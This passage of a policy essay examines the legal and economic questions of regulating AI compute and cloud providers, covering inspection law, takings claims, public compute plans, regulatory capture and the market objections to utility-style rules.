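Inspectors also have to respect the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. Under *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a safety inspector generally needs a warrant if a business refuses entry. The inspector can get one without suspecting a crime, by showing a judge that the agency chose the site under a neutral plan, such as visiting every large cluster once a year.

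The closest case to customer checks is *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to record their guests' details and show the register to any police officer who asked. The hotels did not contest the duty to keep records, but they won on the inspections because an owner who refused could be arrested without first getting a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. A compute law could make providers keep identity records, but it should let them challenge a demand to see those records before any penalty. The tribunal that reviews suspensions could hear these challenges within a day or two, and officials could still act at once in an emergency.

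An exception lets inspectors enter businesses in "closely regulated" industries without a warrant if a statute sets clear limits. In *Patel* the Court counted only four such industries: liquor, guns, mines and car scrapyards. It excluded hotels partly because running one does not inherently pose a clear and significant risk to the public. The government would argue that a cluster able to train the most advanced models does pose such a risk. That argument might persuade a court, but Congress would be unwise to rely on it when a warrant procedure would add so little burden.

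Much of the checking can be done without searching anyone's work. Egan and Heim point out that a provider can apply their customer-check scheme using details from the order, without opening the customer's code or data. A regulator that wanted to read a customer's code would also have to deal with the customer's privacy rights.

Companies may also object to disclosure rules that involve no physical inspection. In December 2025 xAI sued California over a law that makes developers publish a general description of their training data, arguing that the law took its trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026 a federal court refused to block the law because xAI had not shown that such general disclosures threatened any secret. xAI appealed. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, expects more of these cases as disclosure rules become more detailed.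 The Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property since 1984, and an appeals court later struck down a Massachusetts law that would have revealed tobacco companies' ingredients.

Musser recommends that laws state clearly whether the government may later publish the information it receives, and give companies a way to claim compensation, such as arbitration, so that a court has less reason to strike down the whole statute. A compute regulator can avoid most of these legal problems by keeping what it learns confidential. It needs details such as how a cluster's cooling or network works, but the public mostly needs to know whether the site passed inspection.

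### Why the duties probably need a statute

An agency might try to reach the same result by declaring that compute already falls under an existing law, much as the FCC did with broadband. To impose net neutrality, which stops internet providers from blocking or discriminating against lawful content, the FCC had to classify broadband as a "telecommunications service" under the Communications Act rather than a lightly regulated "information service". It did so in 2015, reversed the decision in 2017 and restored it in 2024.

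Courts had accepted the earlier changes under the *Chevron* doctrine, which required judges to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in June 2024. On 2 January 2025 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, read the statute for itself, decided that broadband was an information service and struck down the rules. The Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) explains that other agencies' new rules could also be struck down, even if they rest on legal theories that courts once accepted.

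The cloud would be a harder case for the FCC than broadband was. The Communications Act defines an information service as offering a capability for, among other things, "storing", "processing" and "retrieving" information over telecommunications, which comes close to describing AWS. The FCC would also face the "major questions" doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of vast economic and political importance. The Sixth Circuit did not need to apply the doctrine to broadband, but price control for the whole cloud industry would likely lead challengers to raise it.

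Emergency powers are no substitute. Heim and colleagues note that President Biden's order based its reporting rule for foreign customers on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. That law concerns foreign threats, so it is a poor basis for permanent duties towards American hospitals. States have more freedom, and California, Washington and New York already have their own net neutrality rules. But a state would struggle to supervise a provider whose faults spread across regions.

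A statute would also give investors notice. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* warns that waiting gives AI companies time to entrench their economic and political power. Property law is another reason not to wait. Under *Penn Central*, an owner who built before the rules existed can at least argue that they upset reasonable expectations. That argument is much weaker for an owner who builds afterwards. With $670 billion of construction in one year, delay would quickly increase the amount of property built before the rules.

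### The European approach

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property and the freedom to conduct a business, but it allows limits. Article 17 lets the law regulate the use of property as far as the general interest requires. Courts usually ask whether a measure is proportionate, meaning that it suits its purpose, goes no further than necessary and leaves the core of the right intact.

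Under this approach, judges can accept forced access that might trouble an American court. In *Sky Österreich* (2013), Sky had paid for exclusive Austrian rights to Europa League football. EU law required it to let the public broadcaster show short news extracts for no more than the extra cost of providing them, which was zero. The Court of Justice upheld the rule because the public's interest in information justified a narrow limit on Sky's business. A company forced to hand over a tenth of a data centre on the same terms would have a much stronger case, because Sky had to give up only ninety seconds of football.

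Inspection rules also differ in the EU. Competition officials there can enter a company's offices under a European Commission decision, without a judge's prior approval, as long as a court can fully review the inspection afterwards. A European compute regulator could probably work the same way, in which case the company would get its hearing later than the hotels did in *Patel*.

### Three plans for public computing

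A government that owned compute itself could avoid some of these disputes. In the United States, the plans on offer are small or hypothetical.

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a National Science Foundation pilot, combines government supercomputers with machines and cloud credits from companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia. Nagar and Eaves (2025), in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, calculate that it offers about 3.77 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, equivalent to roughly 5,000 H100 chips. That is about a thousandth of Google's holding. A single job using all of it at 30 per cent efficiency would take 2.8 years to reach 10²⁶ operations. Renting the same number of chips at $2 an hour would cost about $88 million a year, so the small size reflects political choice more than expense.

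CalCompute would be a public cluster for researchers and startups in California. SB 53, the state law that also regulates frontier developers, only sets up a group to plan the cluster. Nagar and Eaves found no specifics in the bill, so CalCompute's capacity can't be compared with NAIRR's.

*After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali 2026) suggests how governments could build a public cloud cheaply. If the AI boom collapsed, some neoclouds and financing companies would go bankrupt, and governments could buy their data centres at a large discount. The national laboratories or state computing centres would run them, perhaps as part of NAIRR, alongside private clouds. Ramzanali warns public buyers not to drive up prices by bidding against each other, and doesn't specify how large the public cloud should be.

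| Plan | Size | Status | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | About 5,000 H100-equivalents in 2025 | Still a pilot in March 2026 | Wider access for researchers |
| CalCompute | Not decided | Planning | Wider access for researchers and startups |
| Public cloud from stranded data centres | Not stated | A proposal that depends on a crash | Wider access, and perhaps some backup capacity |

A data centre bought cheaply can still be expensive to keep. If electricity costs $70 per megawatt-hour, a 100-megawatt site running at full capacity uses about $61 million of it a year, not counting staff and repairs. The chips may also be several years old by the time of the auction, and after a crash the government would be buying replacements while its tax revenue was falling.

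Other governments have gone further. EuroHPC, which shares supercomputers among European countries, has a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027, according to Nagar and Eaves. Researchers use the supercomputers for free, and companies can join if they publish their results. Chinese cities have opened more than 30 computing centres, and national programmes there aim to let researchers buy compute much as they buy electricity.

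### Would public ownership reduce the risk?

Present plans for public compute would hardly reduce the risk from outages. NAIRR mostly serves researchers, who would lose a day's work if it failed for a day, and it would not make the hospitals and helplines that depend on AWS any safer. Ramzanali's cloud could help if part of it were kept in reserve to take over essential services, but idle machines would not expand access to compute, and the laboratories would come under pressure to use them. Public ownership also does not prevent software defects.

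A public owner has an advantage in preventing harmful use because it loses no profit by turning away a suspicious customer. But wider access means more users to check, and a public body that refuses service on political grounds may be even more worrying than a company that does. NAIRR's reliance on commercial clouds also limits its independence. Ramzanali cites experts who warned that paying for researchers' cloud credits would strengthen the companies that already dominate.

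Victims might even be worse off in court. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the US government for its employees' negligence, but it doesn't allow strict liability claims or suits over policy choices left to officials' discretion. A decision to postpone a backup system for budget reasons might count as such a choice. The government could at least afford a very large claim, if Congress chose to pay it.

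Taking over the private clouds would affect public risk far more but also cost far more, since the Fifth Amendment would require the government to buy them. The Volokh Conspiracy argues that a state monopoly would make dangerous AI more dangerous because it would give politicians all the power, and advises supporters never to create powers they would not trust their opponents with. That is a strong argument against nationalisation, but a much weaker one against a public cloud that competes with private ones, or against inspectors who own none of the clouds.

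### The Atomic Energy Commission

The US Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to take over the wartime bomb programme, and gave it sole ownership of nuclear material. In 1954 a law let private companies build reactors. The same commission then had to encourage nuclear power, protect the public from it and continue making weapons.

Fermi 1, an experimental reactor near Detroit, showed how these jobs could conflict. In 1956 the commission's own safety advisers reported too little evidence that the reactor would be safe at that site. The commission, which wanted private companies to build reactors, withheld the report from the public and issued a construction permit. Ten years later a loose piece of metal blocked coolant flow and part of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt. By the early 1970s critics were accusing the commission of being too close to the industry, and in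 1974 Congress split it up, giving responsibility for safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

An agency that had persuaded Congress to pay for a public cloud would have a similar reason to play down a bad safety report about it. Ramzanali's plan runs this risk because the national laboratories that might run the cloud belong to the Department of Energy, which inherited the old commission's weapons and research work and still largely regulates nuclear safety at its own sites. If the department acquired data centres as well, a separate agency should inspect them, publish its findings and be able to close one without the department's consent.

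## The objection from market provision

Critics of utility regulation can accept that a legislature may lawfully regulate compute operators and still think it would do more harm than good. They argue that rival providers already discipline one another, that regulation would slow investment and drive operators abroad, that the industry would capture or outpace its regulators, and that contracts, insurance and private certification can deal with the risk. Some of these claims concern what customers pay and others concern risks to third parties, so evidence for one is of little use in judging the rest.

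### Do rivals already discipline providers?

Supply is growing quickly. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That is slower than the roughly sixfold growth of 2023, but quarterly additions still double every nine months.

Newcomers supply some of this capacity. CoreWeave had revenue of $1.9 billion in 2024 and now expects $13 billion to $13.3 billion for 2026 (Kitson, 2026, *CoreWeave raises 2026 revenue forecast amid growing demand for AI infrastructure*). Nebius, a specialist cloud provider based in Amsterdam, signed four contracts in one quarter that averaged more than $1 billion each.

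For about two years, prices fell, as defenders of the market would predict. IntuitionLabs cites an index in which the hourly rental price of an H100 chip fell from $6.62 in late 2023 to $2.83 in February 2026. One-year contracts were cheaper still and reached a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Providers with idle machines undercut one another to rent them out before a newer chip arrived.

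Demand then outgrew supply, and by March 2026 the same one-year contract cost $2.35 and providers could insist on larger prepayments and longer terms. KSL's *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars* reports that Nebius raised its rates for selected Nvidia chips by 17 to 21 per cent from 1 October, its second increase in three months. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 as the mid-October price in deals with specialist clouds and $3.53 as the median advertised price.

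Rising prices in a shortage don't show that competition has failed, since they also encourage companies to build more capacity. But they do show that competition protects customers much better when providers have spare machines. The price gap between providers is harder to reconcile with strong competition. In September 2026, Amazon, Google and Microsoft charged about $6.88 to $14.24 per chip-hour without a long contract, while specialist providers charged $1.99 to $6.79. Better service and newer chips may explain part of the difference, and the switching costs described earlier probably explain some of the rest.

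The newcomers also depend partly on the incumbents for business. Nebius has a $27 billion contract with Meta and another large one with Microsoft. SemiAnalysis describes deals in which a big cloud company rents machines from a specialist and passes the capacity on to an AI developer. An entrant whose main customer is an incumbent adds chips to the market without taking much business from the incumbent. That may be one reason the largest owners' share of AI compute rose even as new companies entered the market.

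The claim about rivalry is partly right. Providers compete enough to make price control a bad idea, but that competition doesn't protect a customer that can't afford to switch providers.

### What happened to airlines and trucks

Supporters of market provision can cite the history of American airlines as evidence. Until 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares. In forty years it admitted no new major national carrier. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas were outside its control, and they charged roughly half as much for trips of similar length.

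Congress ended the Civil Aeronautics Board's control of airline fares and routes in stages after 1978. The economists Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston estimated in *The Evolution of the Airline Industry* (1995) that fares were about 22 per cent lower than they would have been under continued regulation. They compared actual fares with a projection of the board's old fare formula, adjusted for changes in costs, because better aircraft had already been making flying cheaper for decades. The estimate therefore assumes that the board would have kept setting fares in much the same way.

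Trucking is a similar case. A haulier once needed a certificate from the Interstate Commerce Commission to carry particular goods on particular routes, and existing hauliers could object to a newcomer's application. The commission began to relax these rules in the late 1970s, and Congress went further in 1980. According to the economist Thomas Gale Moore, the number of licensed hauliers more than doubled during the 1980s, and rates for full truckloads fell by about 25 per cent after inflation between 1977 and 1982. A deep recession also pushed rates down in those years. Some of the saving came from drivers' pay rather than better use of trucks. Nancy Rose found in a 1987 study that unionised drivers' wage advantage over non-union drivers fell from about 50 per cent to under 30 per cent.

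Both cases are strong evidence against letting a regulator control prices and entry in a market that new firms can join, but not against safety duties, because Congress kept those. The Federal Aviation Administration kept certifying aircraft, pilots and maintenance, and flying kept getting safer. Airlines can now set their own fares, but they still can't decide for themselves how often to inspect an engine. A compute regime with safety duties and no price control would follow the same pattern.

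### Would regulation slow investment?

The net neutrality debate produced a lot of research on this question, much of it by people who had taken a side. When the FCC reclassified broadband in 2015, opponents predicted that companies would build less.

The simplest studies added up what the companies spent. The economist Hal Singer found that spending by twelve large providers fell by 5.6 per cent between 2014 and 2016. Free Press, an advocacy group that supported the rules, found that spending was about 5 per cent higher in the two years after the decision than in the two years before. The totals differ largely because they count different things. Singer, for instance, left out AT&T's spending in Mexico and on satellite television, and the phones that Sprint leased to customers. Neither total shows what the companies would have spent without the rules.

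George Ford of the Phoenix Center, a think tank critical of the rules, tried to estimate their effect on investment by comparing telecommunications with industries whose investment had previously followed a similar path. He found that telecommunications investment was 20 to 30 per cent lower than expected from 2011 to 2015. He counted from 2010, when the FCC first raised the possibility of reclassification, reasoning that the threat was enough to deter investors. His estimate depends on that date and on the choice of comparison industries. Christopher Hooton, who worked for a trade association of internet companies that supported the rules, compared the United States with other developed countries and found no clear effect.

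In a broader study, Wolfgang Briglauer and three colleagues followed 32 developed countries from 2003 to 2019, which adopted net neutrality rules at different times or not at all. They estimated that the rules cut new investment in fibre networks by 22 to 25 per cent. They also tried to correct for the possibility that the state of a country's networks had influenced its decision to regulate. This seems the most informative of these studies, though countries differ in many ways that such corrections can miss.

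A reasonable reading of the evidence is that rules on how a network treats its customers can reduce investment by anywhere from nothing to a quarter. If additions of compute grow 2.5-fold a year, even a one-off cut of 25 per cent would cause a fairly short delay of just under four months. The loss would be much larger if regulation lowered the growth rate itself.

Safety duties would affect investment mainly by causing delay. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, estimated that a one-gigawatt AI data centre could bring in nearly $50 billion a year, according to *直击英伟达财报电话会，Token降价、旧芯片涨租*, 王 and 谭's (2026) account of the company's November earnings call. Inspections and recovery drills that cost $50 million a year would take 0.1 per cent of that revenue, while a licence that arrived a month late would cost about $4 billion. Kress has a motive to estimate high because Nvidia sells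 the equipment, but the delay would still cost far more than the inspections and drills if the true revenue were a fifth as large. A legislature worried about investment should therefore set firm deadlines for the regulator's decisions before it weakens the duties.

### Averch and Johnson on guaranteed returns

Price control can also lead to too much investment. In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson studied a monopoly whose regulator limits its profit to a set percentage of its capital. They showed that if this percentage is higher than the cost of the capital, the firm will use more equipment, and less of everything else, than it would if it produced the same output as cheaply as possible.

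Suppose capital costs the firm *r* a year for each dollar, and labour costs a wage of *w*. An unregulated firm keeps buying equipment until

extra output per dollar of capital ÷ extra output per hour of labour = *r* ÷ *w*

With an allowed return of *s*, where *s* is greater than *r*, the right-hand side becomes

(*r* – *a*) ÷ *w*, where *a* = λ(*s* – *r*) ÷ (1 – λ)

The number λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, measures how much the profit limit constrains the firm. Since *a* is positive, the firm behaves as though capital were cheaper than it is.

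A compute operator might be able to serve its growing workload either by buying another $1 billion of chips that last five years or by paying $150 million a year for engineers to schedule jobs better on the chips it has. Capital costs the operator 7 per cent, and the regulator allows it a return of 9 per cent.

| First year, in millions of dollars | More chips | Better scheduling |
|---|---|---|
| Actual cost, including capital | 270 | 150 |
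| What customers pay | 290 | 150 |
| Gain to the operator | 20 | 0 |

In a competitive market the operator would hire the engineers, but under this form of price control it gains by buying the chips instead, and customers pay $140 million more than necessary.

The effect disappears if the allowed return equals the cost of capital, and a return below that cost leads firms to build too little. The effect also weakens when price reviews are years apart, because a firm that cuts its costs can keep the savings until the next review. In studies of American power companies, Léon Courville found the predicted excess of capital in 1974, but William Boyes found no sign of it in 1976.

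This argument is against one method of setting prices, which most safety duties don't depend on. It could matter if a regulator let operators earn a return on safety spending. Operators would then have a reason to prefer a second set of generators to a better-trained night shift, even where the night shift would prevent more outages.

### Captured and outdated regulators

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, explains how an industry can capture its regulator without corruption. The companies know far more than the officials do, they meet with the officials constantly, and the officials come to rely on the companies' view of what is practical. The old trucking rules fit this account well. Existing hauliers had helped keep out newcomers for decades, and both their trade association and the main drivers' union opposed deregulation.

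Ball also worries that industries AI might disrupt would lobby an AI regulator. Lawyers, doctors and media companies could ask it for rules that protect their own work. This danger is greater for a regulator that decides what AI may do than for one that inspects data centres, though an inspector with broad enough powers could face the same pressure.

Regulators may also lack the means to do their job. Ball cites the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls on chips. Both parties have supported the controls, yet the bureau has outdated computer systems and too little funding from Congress to enforce the controls properly. The same department would be an obvious choice to run customer checks.

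Telecommunications security provides a recent test. Beginning in 2021, Salt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state, broke into at least eight American carriers and reached the carriers' systems for lawful wiretaps. Ramzanali (2026) told a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali* that the attackers relied largely on stolen passwords and known flaws that the carriers had not repaired. In January 2025 the FCC required carriers to secure their networks. In November the commission, under a new chairman, dropped that requirement and accepted voluntary commitments instead.

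Both sides can use this case. Carriers that competed for customers had left basic security undone, which counts against relying on the market. But the regulator acted only after the break-ins and retreated within a year. Ball points out that the wiretap systems existed partly because the government had required them, so a legal mandate helped create the weakness. Ball fears that requiring monitoring to be built into AI chips would create a similar one. This risk is a good reason for a compute regulator to rely on billing records and other data from outside the chips where it can.

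This objection affects which duties are worth imposing, but it doesn't make regulation pointless. A regulator that decides who may enter a market, or what a fair price is, has wide discretion, which companies can spend years trying to influence. A duty to restore hospital services within four hours leaves less room for persuasion, because a drill can show whether the provider meets the limit. Such a duty also stays useful longer than a rule about particular equipment. But someone still has to set the limit, and the provider will know better than anyone else what is feasible.

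### Would operators move away?

Evidence from other industries suggests that factories respond to local rules. In a 2002 study, Michael Greenstone compared American counties that had to tighten air pollution controls in the 1970s and 1980s with counties that did not. He estimated that polluting industries in the stricter counties lost about 590,000 jobs over fifteen years relative to the others. Some of these jobs moved to the more lenient counties, so the national loss was smaller.

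Data centre developers can similarly choose where to build within the United States. Ramzanali counts more than 100 municipalities, as well as New York State, with a moratorium on data centres. A developer turned away by one of them can often try the next county, which is a strong argument against leaving safety duties to states and cities.

Leaving the country is harder. A developer needs land, a lot of electricity and permission to import the chips. An operator that serves hospitals also has to keep its machines fairly close to its users, and if the law applied to operators based on whom they serve, moving abroad wouldn't exempt it. Training is easier to move because it doesn't require quick responses to users. The relocation claim is therefore strongest for private training clusters and weakest for the cloud regions whose failure would hurt the most people.

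Rules that are easy to evade also tend to expand. Ball describes how American export controls on chips began in 2022 as narrow limits on sales to China. Smuggling and other workarounds followed, and within a little over two years the government had drafted rules on data centres almost everywhere. A compute law could expand similarly if operators kept finding sites just outside its scope.

### Licensed private certifiers

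Ball's own answer to slow and captured regulators is to make them compete. A legislature would set up a commission to license several private bodies, each with its own safety and security standards. An AI developer could choose one, meet its standards and submit to a yearly audit. In return, people harmed by a user's misuse of the developer's models could not sue the developer in tort.

A developer would lose the protection by acting recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, and a certifier could withdraw it from a developer that broke the standards. If a certifier ignored violations, the commission could revoke its licence, and every developer it had certified would lose protection at once. Ball intends this to stop developers from choosing the most lenient certifier, since each developer's protection would depend on how the others behaved. A legislature could also restrict the protection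 to incidents that cause less than a fixed amount of damage, such as $500 million.

Ball designed the scheme for developers and thinks compute governance is unsuitable as a general way to govern AI within the United States. Parts of the scheme could still apply to compute operators. A certifier could check that a cloud provider identifies its large tenants and keeps proper records, and the provider would probably value protection from lawsuits over what those tenants do. Certifiers could also pay engineers more and update their standards faster than a government can.

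A provider would gain little from further immunity for outages, because courts already shield utilities from most claims over interrupted service and cloud contracts limit the rest. It would need another reason to join, such as permission to serve hospitals and emergency lines. Ball favourably mentions a proposal to give large data centres easier federal permits if they accept strict cybersecurity requirements, and a similar exchange could cover backup and recovery.

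The protection would also not cover most of the break-ins of 2026. Ball would keep developers liable for harm from their own use of their models, which should include OpenAI's tests. That exclusion is sensible, but it means the scheme adds no incentive to prevent the kind of incident that has done the most documented damage so far.

The small number of large operators is a more serious problem. If one certifier had Amazon, Microsoft and Google as clients, losing any of them might cost it a third of its income. Credit rating agencies had similar incentives before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that issued mortgage securities paid for the ratings and could shop around for good ones. Ball admits that revoking a certifier's licence is a blunt instrument. It would strip all three companies of protection on the same day, so the commission might never do it.

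Because the scheme is voluntary, the least careful companies could also stay out. Ball replies that they would still be exposed to lawsuits, which is somewhat persuasive for harmful use but hardly at all for outages. Private certifiers therefore look more promising as inspectors within a compulsory regime. Every operator would have to be inspected but could choose its certifier, and the regulator could assign a different one every few years.

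### Losses that appear in no price

The main reply to the case for markets is that competition makes providers serve their customers, while public risk falls largely on other people. Suppose a backup system would cost a provider $30 million a year and save an average of $60 million a year, $10 million for its customers and $50 million for other people. The system is worth having, but customers will pay at most $10 million extra for it. A provider that installs it has to absorb the other $20 million or raise prices further and lose business to a rival without one. More competition makes this worse because it leaves the provider less profit to cover the difference.

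Defenders of markets have a good answer for the many third parties who are customers of the businesses that rent compute. If a business's helpline fails, it may lose customers, so it has a reason to demand better service from its cloud provider. This incentive can work well when one company fails by itself. In a large outage, though, its competitors' helplines may be down too, so callers have nowhere better to go and neither the business nor its provider loses customers to a more reliable rival. The incentive also doesn't protect the victim of an attack launched from rented machines, who may have no dealings with the renter, the provider or any of their customers.

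Contracts also protect customers less when capacity is scarce. 赵 reports in *GPU云服务掀涨价潮* that the big cloud companies used to impose severe terms on the data centre owners they rented from. Under one contract, a single rack failure could cancel six months' rent. The owners have begun to soften such clauses as they have gained bargaining power. If Microsoft can no longer insist on harsh penalties for downtime, a hospital's software supplier is unlikely to get better terms. Insurance doesn't make up for weaker contracts when losses are largest, as the limits on AI policies showed.

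This reply refutes the claim that private contracts can deal with public risk by themselves, but not the claims about regulators and relocation. Even if contracts don't protect people outside them, those people might be worse off under an agency that banned a useful safety measure or drove training clusters to a country with no inspectors. Someone who wants safety duties has to design them to meet those objections.

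### Asking the public for money

Companies' requests for government support give some reason to doubt that all this risk is private. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government could provide a guarantee "that allows the financing to happen". After an outcry she withdrew the suggestion, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. But a few weeks earlier OpenAI had asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and servers.

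Private companies can also provide guarantees. Nvidia has agreed to back OpenAI's lease of a campus in Ohio for up to $105 billion, and in exchange the campus will use only Nvidia equipment, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). The guarantee takes effect for each of the nine buildings when that building is ready for use. If OpenAI stopped paying rent, Nvidia's shareholders would bear the first loss, as the market's defenders say they should.

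Even this project isn't wholly private. The US government controls its power supply, which Japan is funding under a trade deal, and the commerce secretary has helped decide who gets the power, according to *Nvidia in Talks With OpenAI to Guarantee $250 Billion Financing* (Gardizy, Ramkumar and Driebusch, 2026). Ramzanali reports that at least 37 states subsidise data centres or give them tax breaks, costing Georgia, Texas, Virginia and Ohio more than $1 billion a year each. In Missouri a developer can avoid all state and local sales tax by investing $25 million and creating ten jobs.

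Critics on the left and the right object to further government help for AI companies. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (*The Nation*), Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) accuse the White House of shielding AI from economic reality. In *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* (the conservative *New American*), Kyrylenko (2026) objects that public stakes in AI companies would concentrate more power in Washington.

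Tax breaks and other subsidies weaken the argument that operators owe the public nothing because they take all the financial risk themselves. They don't prove that data centres endanger anyone, since governments subsidise film studios too, and an investor's financial loss is different from harm to a patient. Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025) compares the present situation with that of the American railways, which received public land and cheap loans in the 1860s. Congress attached few duties towards ordinary customers to that aid, and passed the Interstate Commerce Act only after decades of complaints. Brookings concludes that any aid to AI infrastructure should carry a duty of equal access. For reducing public risk, more useful conditions would be tested backups, sound customer checks and cooperation with inspectors.

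Conditions on aid don't apply to an operator that never asks for any, but such an operator may still end up with public money. Epoch AI estimated in June that the five largest cloud companies were on course to spend more on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in. Some smaller cloud companies depend heavily on debt. If a heavily indebted provider failed while hospitals were running on its machines, a government would probably pay to keep them on, much as California could not let PG&E stop supplying electricity. It would be cheaper to require the provider to prepare a plan for handing over those services while it still had the money to do so.
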